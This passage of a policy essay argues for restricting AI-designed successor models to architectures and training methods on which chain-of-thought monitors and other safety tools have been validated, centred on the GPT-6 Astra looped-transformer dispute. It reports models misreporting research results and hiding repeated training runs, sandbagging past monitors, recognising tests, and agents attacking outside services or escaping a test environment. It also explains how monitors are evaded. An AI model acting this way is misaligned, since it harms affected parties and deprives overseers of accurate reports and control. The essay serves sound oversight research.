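# Restricting AI-Designed Successor Models to Vetted Architectures and Training Methods

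## How AI helps build its successors, and how safety is checked

Companies that develop large AI models now use their existing models to help build the next ones. The models write code, run experiments, monitor training runs and sometimes carry out part of the training themselves. A model that an earlier AI system helped design or train is called a successor model. Safety researchers have several tools for finding out what a model is doing, but they developed these tools on one broad kind of model, and the tools can fail on other kinds. One proposal in AI governance would therefore let AI systems improve models only within designs on which the safety tools have passed tests, and hold back other designs until the tools have passed tests on those too.

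### What goes into one generation of models

A model's architecture is the layout of its computation, including its layers and what passes between them. Nearly all leading models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each token, it passes lists of numbers through a fixed stack of layers, and the last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. The model picks one, adds it to the text so far and repeats the process. Each layer changes the numbers according to the model's weights, which are adjustable values that start out random. A large model has billions of them.

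The training method is the procedure that sets those weights. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a vast body of mostly human-written text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to make the correct token more likely. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug, a checker scores each attempt, and the algorithm makes the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely. Developers can reward only the final answer or also how the reasoning behind it looks, and this choice matters a good deal for safety.

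A design consists of an architecture and a training method. Developers also add software to a finished model that lets it run programs, search the web, keep notes or start copies of itself. These tools can add a lot to what the model can do, but they are not part of the design because they change neither its architecture nor its weights.

A successor can differ from its predecessor at any of these points. In the mildest case, it keeps the same design and gets more data or computing power. It may also get a new reward scheme, a new algorithm for learning from its mistakes, or a new layout, such as a looped transformer, which runs its internal state through the same layers several times before producing each token. An AI system can already do some of this work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol carried out Luna's post-training,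 the stage after pretraining, from a single, rather loosely worded prompt.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of work inside the company, lists the steps for getting a change into a real model. Researchers think up an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and misaligned behaviour during training, and integrate the ideas that worked into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole process.

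### How much of this work AI now does

The simplest measure of AI's role in building its successors is code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. By mid-August, agents (models that work through a task on their own, using software tools) in OpenAI's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour.

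Completed tasks are a better guide than volume. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November, covers tasks that researchers gave to agents and that would take a person two to four hours. Agents completed an estimated 46% of them unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those involving complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. These percentages cover only work that researchers chose to delegate, presumably work they expected to go well. They also leave out most of the decision-making. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning was a tiny fraction of what agents produced, and people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

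The best outside estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, training compute and staffing data, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate varies with the method. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across ways of analysing the benchmarks, and a drop to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR's staff tentatively credit AI with about 80% of the current acceleration.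 Outsiders cannot check that judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) guesses that researchers' labour would have to speed up roughly tenfold for overall progress to double. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress, which lets a model reach the same capability with less training compute, so the growth rates of the two add. If each used to supply half of the growth, and training compute keeps growing as before, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double. Cotra allows for two to three times. Algorithmic progress in turn needs both labour and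 compute for experiments. In a simple model that weights them equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour would have to speed up four to nine times. Cotra's guess is above that range because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The guess is very uncertain, but Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

AI models do much less well on tests of invention. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them for a new post-training technique that would beat a strong baseline. Their results were compared with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique recently invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had internet access or had seen the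 paper on that technique. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training down, and at equal training time the part of it that counted achieved 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, though the model claimed that it had. Both models had repeated near-identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left it out.

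MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a similar failure. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days, thousands of dollars of compute and the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original researchers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Agents do better when someone else has defined success. In an Anthropic experiment from April 2026, agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores, compared with about 23% for two human researchers in a week. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Agents also show early signs of more originality. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports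 that Fable introduced innovations in a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, while the older Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly trimmed the training schedule.

METR's doubling and Epoch AI's 15% conflict less than they appear to. METR's staff also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. So far AI has mainly sped up the building and testing of ideas that people supply. That may be enough to change designs quickly, since turning an idea for a new architecture or reward scheme into a working experiment now takes far less labour.

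### Three kinds of safety tool

The safety check that depends most on a model's design is reading its chain of thought, the text it writes for itself while working on a problem. This text makes up for a limit of the transformer, whose fixed number of layers allows only so many steps in a row before the model must produce a token. Results from late layers can reach early ones only through tokens that the model writes and then reads back. If the layers allow a hundred steps and a problem takes a thousand, each needing the result of the one before, the model must write down intermediate results at least nine times. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the text as the model's working memory and adds that people can usually read it because pretraining on human writing gives the model a strong tendency to use ordinary language.

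A monitor, usually another model, reads the reasoning a model writes out and flags signs of trouble. The signs can be blatant, as when models about to exploit a flaw in a task wrote "Let's hack". The method requires an architecture that cannot do long reasoning without writing it out, and a training method that neither pushes the text away from plain language nor rewards it for looking harmless. Even then, a harmful act that takes little reasoning may not show up in the text, and a model may write innocent text while the reasoning that matters happens elsewhere.

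Researchers can also inspect a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it runs. One common technique is a probe, a small classifier that learns from examples to recognise a pattern of activations, such as the one that goes with a false statement. Other techniques break activations down into components that a person can label, or alter a component to see how the output changes. All of these techniques require access to the weights, and the tools are specific to what they were fitted on. A probe fitted to one layer of one model gives meaningless results on a model whose layers represent different things. Because inspecting activations does not depend on the model writing anything down, it is the natural candidate for checking models that reason silently. Korbak and colleagues call progress promising but think that reliable tools for overseeing agents will take further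 research breakthroughs.

Behavioural testing depends least on how a model is designed. Testers give the model tasks, including tempting or dangerous ones, and record what it does. They can do much of this without knowing anything about the architecture. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the finished model, a "railfree" version and access to the raw chain of thought. But test results hold only if the model behaves the same way in use, and models sometimes recognise a test. Reading the chain of thought is one way to notice this, so behavioural tests lose some of their value when nobody can read the model's reasoning. The tests also need tasks hard enough to stretch the model, and METR's researchers are running short of them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to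 AI research are getting harder to measure.

To validate a tool on a model design, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer. They can create these by planting misbehaviour, then count how often the tool catches it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model did a software task, sometimes along with a different side task, while another model reviewed its actions and flagged suspicious ones. Detection depended on how strong the monitor was relative to the agent, so a tool that passes at one level of capability may still fail on a stronger model of the same design.

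False alarms matter as much as catches. If one action in ten thousand is sabotage, a monitor that catches 90% of sabotage and wrongly flags 1% of innocent actions will, in a million actions, catch 90 of the 100 bad ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. That is useless if a person must investigate every flag, but may be fine if the system can easily discard the action and try again. Korbak and colleagues add that a monitor should be tested against a red team, people or models that deliberately try to evade it, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how much monitorability is enough. So "validated on a design" means that a named tool has met a stated standard for catches and false alarms on models with that architecture and training method, both in ordinary use and under attack.

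Korbak and colleagues suggested in 2025 that developers might weigh whether to go ahead with an architecture that lacks a readable chain of thought. The proposal turns that suggestion into a rule: *above a stated scale of training, developers may train a successor model only if its architecture and training method together form a design on which named safety tools have been tested and found to work.*

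AI-led research may change model designs faster than people can check that safety tools work on them. Each new design needs new test models, new planted misbehaviour and a new red team. AI can speed up some of this work, and OpenAI hopes that an automated researcher will also do safety research. But Epoch AI's staff had to check every result by hand because the models' write-ups were misleading, and a misleading safety result would do more harm than a misleading benchmark score. OpenAI says it "cannot assume" that safety work will keep pace. If the time between designs halves while the time to validate a tool stays the same, developers will either wait for the checks or train models that nobody knows how to check.

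## The dispute over GPT-6 Astra's looped transformer

Developers rarely disclose the architecture of a leading model, so outsiders seldom get to debate one before its release, but they did in September 2026. On September 1, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that, according to an unnamed person with knowledge of the model's development, OpenAI had used recurrent depth, another name for a looped transformer. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explained the concern that the more thinking a model can do internally, the less it needs to write notes to itself, which leaves a monitor with less to read.

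### How a looped transformer works

A looped transformer reuses some or all of its layers before it produces each token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, explains the method with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026. Nanbeige turns the text into lists of numbers and passes them through 22 layers, each with its own weights. It then feeds the output of layer 22 back into layer 1 and runs all 22 layers again before producing a token. This makes 44 layer steps with the weights of only 22 layers. The second pass gets further than the first because it starts from the first pass's output.

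For a given depth, looping roughly halves the layer weights that a model has to store, but Nanbeige's 44 steps still take about as much arithmetic as 44 separate layers would. Looping also does not shrink the cache (the record of earlier tokens that a model keeps to avoid recomputing them), because each pass needs its own entries. When Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between the two passes, the model got worse.

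Looping gives a developer a somewhat better model for the same budget. Raschka describes a September 2026 study called SMELT, in which researchers ran the middle half of a model's layers twice and made the model narrower, so that looped and ordinary models used about the same compute per token. The looped models needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same accuracy at predicting text. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, gave savings of 50% to 90%, which is hard to reconcile with that comparison. The gain also seems to depend on the task. In another study that Raschka covers, reusing layers improved multi-step mathematics but did not let a model memorise more.

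That is also why looping could move reasoning out of the text. On the earlier thousand-step problem, a model with a hundred steps per pass had to write down intermediate results at least nine times. With two passes per token it has to do so at least four times, and with ten it doesn't have to write down any. This calculation overstates the effect because it treats a repeated pass as being as useful as a fresh set of layers, but looping does reduce how much the model has to write down.

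A looped model still writes out its chain of thought one token at a time, though Kahn's article described the final answer as its only readable output. It carries no more from one token to the next than an ordinary transformer does, but it can do more computation in between. How much more depends on the number of passes, which is easy to change in some looped models. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues trained one with a randomly varying number of passes, so that whoever runs it can choose 8, 32 or 64. Its scores on a test of common sense levelled off after about eight passes, while mathematics and coding benefited from more. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, The Information likened OpenAI's approach to this one.

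### The alarm and OpenAI's reply

Safety researchers reacted within hours. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrusted AI systems, wrote that the news, if true, might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He understood from the article that Astra did only a limited amount of hidden reasoning. His main fear was that developers would take the natural next step and scale up the loops until a model reasoned almost entirely in internal numbers. His colleague Buck Shlegeris warned that OpenAI could raise the number of passes until reading the chain of thought became useless.

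Greenblatt was thinking of an incident in July 2026, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. He had helped investigate, and the investigators relied heavily on the models' chains of thought to work out what had happened. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, made the same point to Kahn and called the use of recurrent depth "potentially reckless".

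Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied a few hours after the story came out that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The computation graph is the full set of arithmetic steps that turn the input into the next token, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. This is close to what researchers call opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation a system can carry out without passing through readable text. GPT-4, from 2023, could not work out much before producing each token. Hashim reasoned that if Astra can do at most twice as much, it must still write down a good deal of its thinking.

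Pachocki neither confirmed nor denied that Astra has loops. His figure would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses some form of looping, and *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* offers a guess of three or four passes. Both are inferences from the leak and Pachocki's one number.

The number reassured some people, but Greenblatt pointed out that it was consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low for now and could easily turn up. An ordinary transformer has no such dial, because making it deeper means training new layers. Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI could get a much deeper and better model out of Astra with little or no further training, whether the design made it natural to add far more depth in the next training run, and whether Astra's ability to reason without text had jumped above the trend.

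Some evidence suggests that developers would not want to use many passes. Nanbeige's developers found that more than two brought small gains, slowed training and made it less stable. Ouro, a 2.6-billion-weight looped model from ByteDance, uses four passes. But these are small models, so they don't establish how many passes would be worthwhile at Astra's size.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low but argued that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. He asked Pachocki to lead an industry-wide standard for monitorability, with proper technical specifications. TNW (2026) noted that both sides had written about the problem together fourteen months earlier. Greenblatt, Shlegeris, Kokotajlo and Pachocki all co-wrote a paper with Korbak and colleagues that urged developers to weigh monitorability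 when choosing an architecture. They therefore agreed on the principle, but had never agreed on how much depth was too much or who would check.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, reports a substantial drop in chain-of-thought monitorability. To measure it, OpenAI gave Astra a task and then asked a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a question about Astra's behavior, such as whether a planted hint had influenced its answer. This monitor could see the chain of thought, the actions and outputs, or everything. *Monitoring Monitorability* defines the score as the share of cases with the behavior that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 90% scores 0.81, and one that flags everything scores zero.

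The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning when it had only the chain of thought. The same was true when it had access to everything, which is how OpenAI monitors Astra in real use. It did better on Astra when it had only actions, but this is only weakly reassuring. In one test Astra was worse than Sol at concealment, and in another the monitor had wrongly flagged Sol. In two others, Astra's final answers were in fact more open about what had influenced them.

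Most of the drop came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought are shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly so. The gap mostly closed when Astra reasoned at greater length, though a gap remained in two sets of tests, one of them about destructive actions.

OpenAI also tested how well Astra can control its own chain of thought by giving it problems with instructions about how the reasoning should look, such as using only lowercase letters. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. This ability is harmless in itself, but a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to make it look innocent.

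The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a test more closely related to the loop, giving Astra competition mathematics problems and allowing no written reasoning. Astra had a 50% chance of solving problems that take a person about 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that it had little time for testing and that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the result. It did not test whether Astra evades monitors in practice.

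OpenAI tested whether Astra could evade monitoring by instructing it to carry out a hidden side task without the monitor noticing. Astra got past monitors that read only the chain of thought much more often than Sol did. Monitors that also saw its actions did far better and missed almost nothing in most tests. When a side task needed a lot of reasoning, Astra could not hide that reasoning. Monitoring Astra worked poorly for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing poorly on a test. On a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, a monitor reading the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging but less than 11% of Astra's after instructions to avoid detection. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. This is serious even though Astra was acting on instructions, because developers use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model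 needs.

OpenAI released the model because Astra respected security and safety limits more often than Sol in its alignment tests. A weakness of such tests is that the model may recognise them. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned possibly being in a test in 41.1% of samples, against 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting. Because this was so common and Apollo had only three days for testing, it did not think the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. OpenAI said it would not accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment holds up, but it did not state the limit.

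### How much of the decline came from the loop

In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not account for Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, and fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the chain of thought directly. Three days later, in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gave his own account of why chain-of-thought monitoring is weakening. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, so some of that training pressure may reach the reasoning. Models are also getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining makes them much smarter before they write anything down.

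Raschka reaches a similar view from the outside. He sees a loop as mostly a way of adding layers, and argues that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes, backtracks less and so writes less. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses about 80% more tokens for similar performance, and nobody thinks Sol is much less interpretable for that reason. This is a good argument against treating short reasoning as proof of a hidden cause. It is less reassuring if adding layers also lets a model do more without text, because a loop that works like added layers would do the same. It also does not explain the jump in control, which appeared even when comparing chains of thought of the same length.

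Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts that greater capability explains much of the decline, but not all of it. Given Astra's general ability, he would have expected it to manage problems of five to nine minutes without written reasoning, but the institute measured about thirty minutes. He calls the unexplained part "dark matter" and lists the loop as one possible cause, along with training that accidentally put pressure on the chain of thought and pretraining text that now contains many examples of companies monitoring chains of thought. He thinks everyone should hope that OpenAI is wrong, because a decline caused purely by capability is the hardest kind to fix.

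One of OpenAI's own findings supports him. OpenAI had earlier found that models' control over their chains of thought fell quickly with more post-training, but in Astra it rose over the course of reinforcement learning. So something about training changed, and OpenAI was still investigating what when the system card came out.

OpenAI's confident denial is also narrow, because it covers only control over the chain of thought. A loop would be expected to affect how much a model can do without writing any text, and the public evidence on that is thin. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate, from experiments on open models, that multiplying the number of layers by 1.3 doubles the length of problem a model can solve without writing. On that estimate, doubling the layers would lengthen it about sixfold. The institute's figures for Sol and Astra differ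 by a factor of nearly nine. The two numbers are not really comparable, because the estimate is shaky, a repeated pass probably does less than new layers, and Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, not with Sol. Still, a difference "within a factor of two" could have a large effect.

Researchers could test the effect of looping by training two models that differ only in whether they loop, or by running one model with different numbers of passes, and then measuring how well each version performs without writing out its reasoning. The system card's monitorability results include no such comparison, and outsiders cannot run one without the weights.

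Whether the loop or the training made Astra hard to monitor matters for a design restriction. If the loop caused much of the problem, a rule about architecture would have caught it before training. If pretraining and reinforcement learning caused it, the same rule would have stopped Astra for the wrong reason and allowed a version without the loop that was just as hard to monitor. A restriction that also covers training methods could catch both problems, but developers change something in their training for almost every new model.

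## The case for restricting designs before training

OpenAI published its findings on Astra's monitorability on the day it released the model, after it had paid for the training. Supporters of a design restriction want developers to assess monitorability before training, when dropping a design wastes little money. They argue that some designs defeat the tools that safety arguments depend on, and that developers can often identify those designs before training. Once a model exists, the money and effort spent on it give the developer a reason to release it. The harm may show up only as a changed trend over several generations, when the developer already depends on the design. AI systems that do research would also make such design choices far more often than people do.

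Much of this argument comes from an online discussion in August 2026 about how to ban latent reasoning, which is multi-step reasoning that a model does in its internal numbers and never writes out. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, proposed a rule about what a monitor must be able to catch. Another participant replied that developers should also commit not to train latent-reasoning models.

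### What a design can take away

Developers who argue that a model is safe enough to use rely heavily on the claim that it could not carry out sophisticated sabotage without getting caught. Hubinger called this the most important argument in current risk reports on alignment. The argument assumes that such sabotage is hard enough that a model must reason about it in writing, and that models are poor at controlling what they write. Astra's much greater control over its chain of thought has since weakened the second assumption. A design that allows long reasoning without text would make the first assumption false.

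Watching what a model does is not a full substitute for reading its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors with access only to actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read the chain of thought, though the later tests on Astra gave a more mixed picture. The most extreme design, described in *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, would drop the written chain of thought altogether and pass the model's full internal state back to its first layer, where today's models pass back a single token. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak called a move to architectures that do more of their reasoning this way probably the most worrying threat to monitoring.

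The participant who replied to Hubinger added that tests of monitorability cover only a few kinds of misbehaviour that testers already know to look for. A chain of thought can also reveal things nobody had thought to test, as it did after the Hugging Face attack. A new design might score as well on the tests but reveal much less of what they miss.

Monitoring has already missed a good deal. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists several incidents besides Hugging Face: OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems, Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a testing environment and hacked several companies. A participant in the August discussion asked how anyone could still rely on the argument that monitors would catch sabotage. These failures don't show that readable reasoning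 is worthless, but they do mean that a design restriction would protect an unreliable safeguard.

### Why decide before the run

Developers can work out some of what a design makes possible without training anything. They can calculate its opaque serial depth, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined and Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns into a specific measure. An ordinary transformer with 100 layer steps has a depth of about 100, however much it writes. A model of the same size that passes its full internal state from each token to the next could chain a million steps over 10,000 tokens. Anyone who can read the training code can also see whether the reward depends on how the chain of thought looks.

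Developers cannot work out before training how well a model will use the depth it has. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, met the same difficulty when it drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The institute would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict that in advance, so it chose to limit computing power, which inspectors can count. A design restriction similarly covers something less important than the model's behaviour, but developers can check it before training.

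A finished model is much harder to stop than a proposed design. The participant who replied to Hubinger expected any rule about results to cause a fight inside the company over every new model. Staff would argue about how hard testers should push the model to evade its monitor, and about whether the results carry over to real use. By then they would have spent months on a model they had strong incentives to ship. In principle a developer could go back to the old architecture and train again, but that is extremely expensive. The participant expected half-measures instead, such as a little extra training to "fix" monitorability, and then another fight over whether it had worked.

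Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) also notes that it is easier for a company to drop a poorly monitorable architecture early in research. National rivalry adds to the pressure not to pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that five days after Astra's release, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America could not pause because China would not. This pressure would be stronger for a developer with a better model ready to release than for one still choosing between designs. Astra's release despite the drop in monitorability fits this pattern, but it does not show that commercial pressure was the deciding factor, because OpenAI also pointed to the model's better behaviour in alignment tests.

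The damage may also be hard to see in any one model. The participant suggested that a new architecture might barely change a model's ability to reason without text at first, but make that ability grow faster from one generation to the next. Suppose models of the old and new designs can both solve problems that take a person four minutes without writing anything down. That time doubles each generation with the old design and increases 2.5-fold with the new one. After one generation the gap is only 25%. If measurements can be off by a factor of two, the gap becomes clear only in the fourth generation, when the new design reaches about 156 minutes and the old one would have reached 64. By then the developer has probably built its software and research around the new design and stopped training large models of the old one, so it can compare the new design only with a projected trend.

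The change in this hypothetical is gradual, but Astra's measured ability to solve problems without writing jumped in a single generation. This suggests that some harms will be obvious early, whether or not the loop caused this one.

Hubinger answered that it is easier to get a new design pulled from the next training run with clear evidence that it harms monitoring than on suspicion alone. The participant agreed that evidence would help, but doubted that researchers could produce it before the model existed, or that it would be convincing even then. By the time they had it, the design might be too entrenched to remove.

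This disagreement depends on whether developers can get good evidence about a design before training it at full scale. If pairs of small models that differ only in design reliably predict what will happen at full scale, Hubinger's approach works, because a developer could reject a bad design before the expensive run. If the effect appears only at full scale, the developer gets the evidence only once the model is finished and people want to release it. No public experiment settles this for the largest models. Until it is settled, Hubinger's approach leaves critics to prove harm, whereas a design restriction requires the developer to show that the safety tools work. The restriction is the better choice if wrongly admitting a design is much harder to undo than wrongly delaying one.

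### Why AI researchers raise the stakes

AI agents already make some of these choices. On PostTrainBench, which tests how well agents can improve an open model through post-training, the best score rose from 9.9% in September 2025 to 23.2% in March 2026. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 468* that Locus, an agent system the company Intology built on Claude Opus 5, has since reached 44.7%. Given more compute, Locus post-trained models that beat the official, human-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B across the whole suite of tests. The model's architecture is already fixed, so the agents change only its training.

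An agent that pursues a benchmark score has no reason to protect monitorability unless it is part of the score. Agents can also try more changes than people can, which gives them more chances to damage it. If one design change in a hundred weakens a safety tool without obvious signs, a team that tries ten changes per generation will usually make no such change, while agents that try a thousand will make about ten. People would then have to find those ten among changes that all improved the score.

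The companies recognise the general problem. OpenAI raised serious unresolved questions about AI that helps build its successors when it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic warned in June 2026 that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Agents are still much better at carrying out ideas than at inventing architectures, so this part of the argument rests more on the trend than on what they do today.

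### The forms a restriction could take

The choice of form matters most for designs that nobody has thought of yet, because a list of allowed designs forbids them until someone adds them. The draft treaty has such a list, the AI Technique Whitelist, for training runs that use between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations. A developer must submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the computing power. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only listed techniques, and both must approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical body can approve a set of small changes in advance so that the developer can adjust the run during training. The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations.

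Scher and colleagues want this list partly because an unlisted method in a training run would be evidence of forbidden research. A list of vetted designs would have a different purpose, to record which designs safety tools work on, though inspectors could check code against it in much the same way.

A list of banned designs permits any new design until someone objects to it. One example of a ban is the commitment Hubinger's respondent wanted, not to train models that reason in latent space. Such a ban would probably be easier to agree on than a list of allowed designs, because it leaves most research unrestricted. But agents that search through thousands of variants could easily find one that defeats a safety tool without matching any description on the list.

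A numerical ceiling on opaque serial depth avoids some of this trouble because it does not depend on what a design is called. Redwood Research wants companies to report the depth of their near-frontier models, perhaps as a multiple of some open model's depth, and to have outsiders verify the figures. Redwood does not propose a maximum, but a rule could use Pachocki's description of OpenAI's models, "within a factor of two of GPT-4", as the limit. Such a rule would treat a loop and a taller stack of layers alike. It would miss harm from rewards, and Redwood notes that agents sharing parts of their caches could communicate in hidden ways while adding little depth.

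Limits on research are the strictest form of restriction, because they apply before anyone proposes a large training run. Article VIII of the draft treaty covers research on training methods that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, on methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. An international office would sort this research into controlled work, which governments monitor, and prohibited work, which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. Research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

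Scher and colleagues call this controversial and normally a bad idea, but they think it is necessary because better algorithms would weaken any limit on computing power. They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, 16 chips could do after one year what used to take 48, and after three years a single chip could do what takes 16 today. Sudden advances could weaken a limit even faster. By one estimate they cite, the transformer alone cut the necessary computing by a factor of 7.2.

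For someone who mainly wants to keep safety tools working, Article VIII goes too far. It would block a more efficient design that is just as easy to monitor, because the article is meant to stop capabilities from growing. The proposal cites precedents such as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default. But one co-author has acknowledged that they do not yet have good answers about the article's details.

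Any of these forms could be voluntary or binding. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy report by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, describes three routes: agreements between companies, domestic measures and international agreements. Domestic measures could include a law requiring advanced models to have a readable chain of thought, or a government policy of buying only models that meet a standard. Which route is necessary depends on how much developers give up by using monitorable designs. However much that is, the report recommends that developers publish monitorability results, that governments build the means to verify compliance, and that outside researchers work on tools for new architectures in case efforts to keep the current ones fail.

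Two softer measures have already been proposed, but a company could adopt both and still train any design it liked. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, asks developers to prefer, "all else equal", not to train chains of thought to look nice. Redwood Research goes further and asks each company to publish a policy on which architectures it considers risky and what evidence would clear them.

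### What the rule would mean for AI research agents

These proposals cover all models above some scale or capability, whether a person or an AI agent chose the design. A July 2026 open letter did address AI-led research. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that the letter had 1,134 signatories from companies building frontier models. But the letter's text, in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is about the pace of progress and does not say which designs agents may use.

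Under a design restriction, agents could still make many changes alone, such as fixing bugs, cleaning data, speeding up code without altering its results, and tuning how fast a model learns. They could also try almost any design in small experiments, because the rule applies only above a certain scale. A person would have to review any change that could affect a safety tool before it went into a large run. Examples include adding passes to a loop, letting agents exchange internal states, and changing what the reward depends on.

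The restrictions would have to cover training methods as well as architectures. An agent might add a small penalty for long reasoning to save money, which would leave the architecture unchanged but give a monitor less to read. Korbak warned in his talk that using a chain-of-thought monitor as part of the reward damages monitorability. An agent could easily do this with good intentions, since the model would appear to misbehave less.

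Reviewers would also have to measure changes from the last vetted design, not from the previous model. Ten successive 10% increases in a model's depth look harmless one at a time, but together they multiply it by about 2.6, well past a twofold limit. Reviewers could not rely on the agent's own account of its changes, given how misleading the models' write-ups were in Epoch AI's experiment. The software that launches large training runs would therefore have to compare the actual code with the vetted design and block any run with differences that a person had not approved.

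## The case for limiting what models can do, not how they are built

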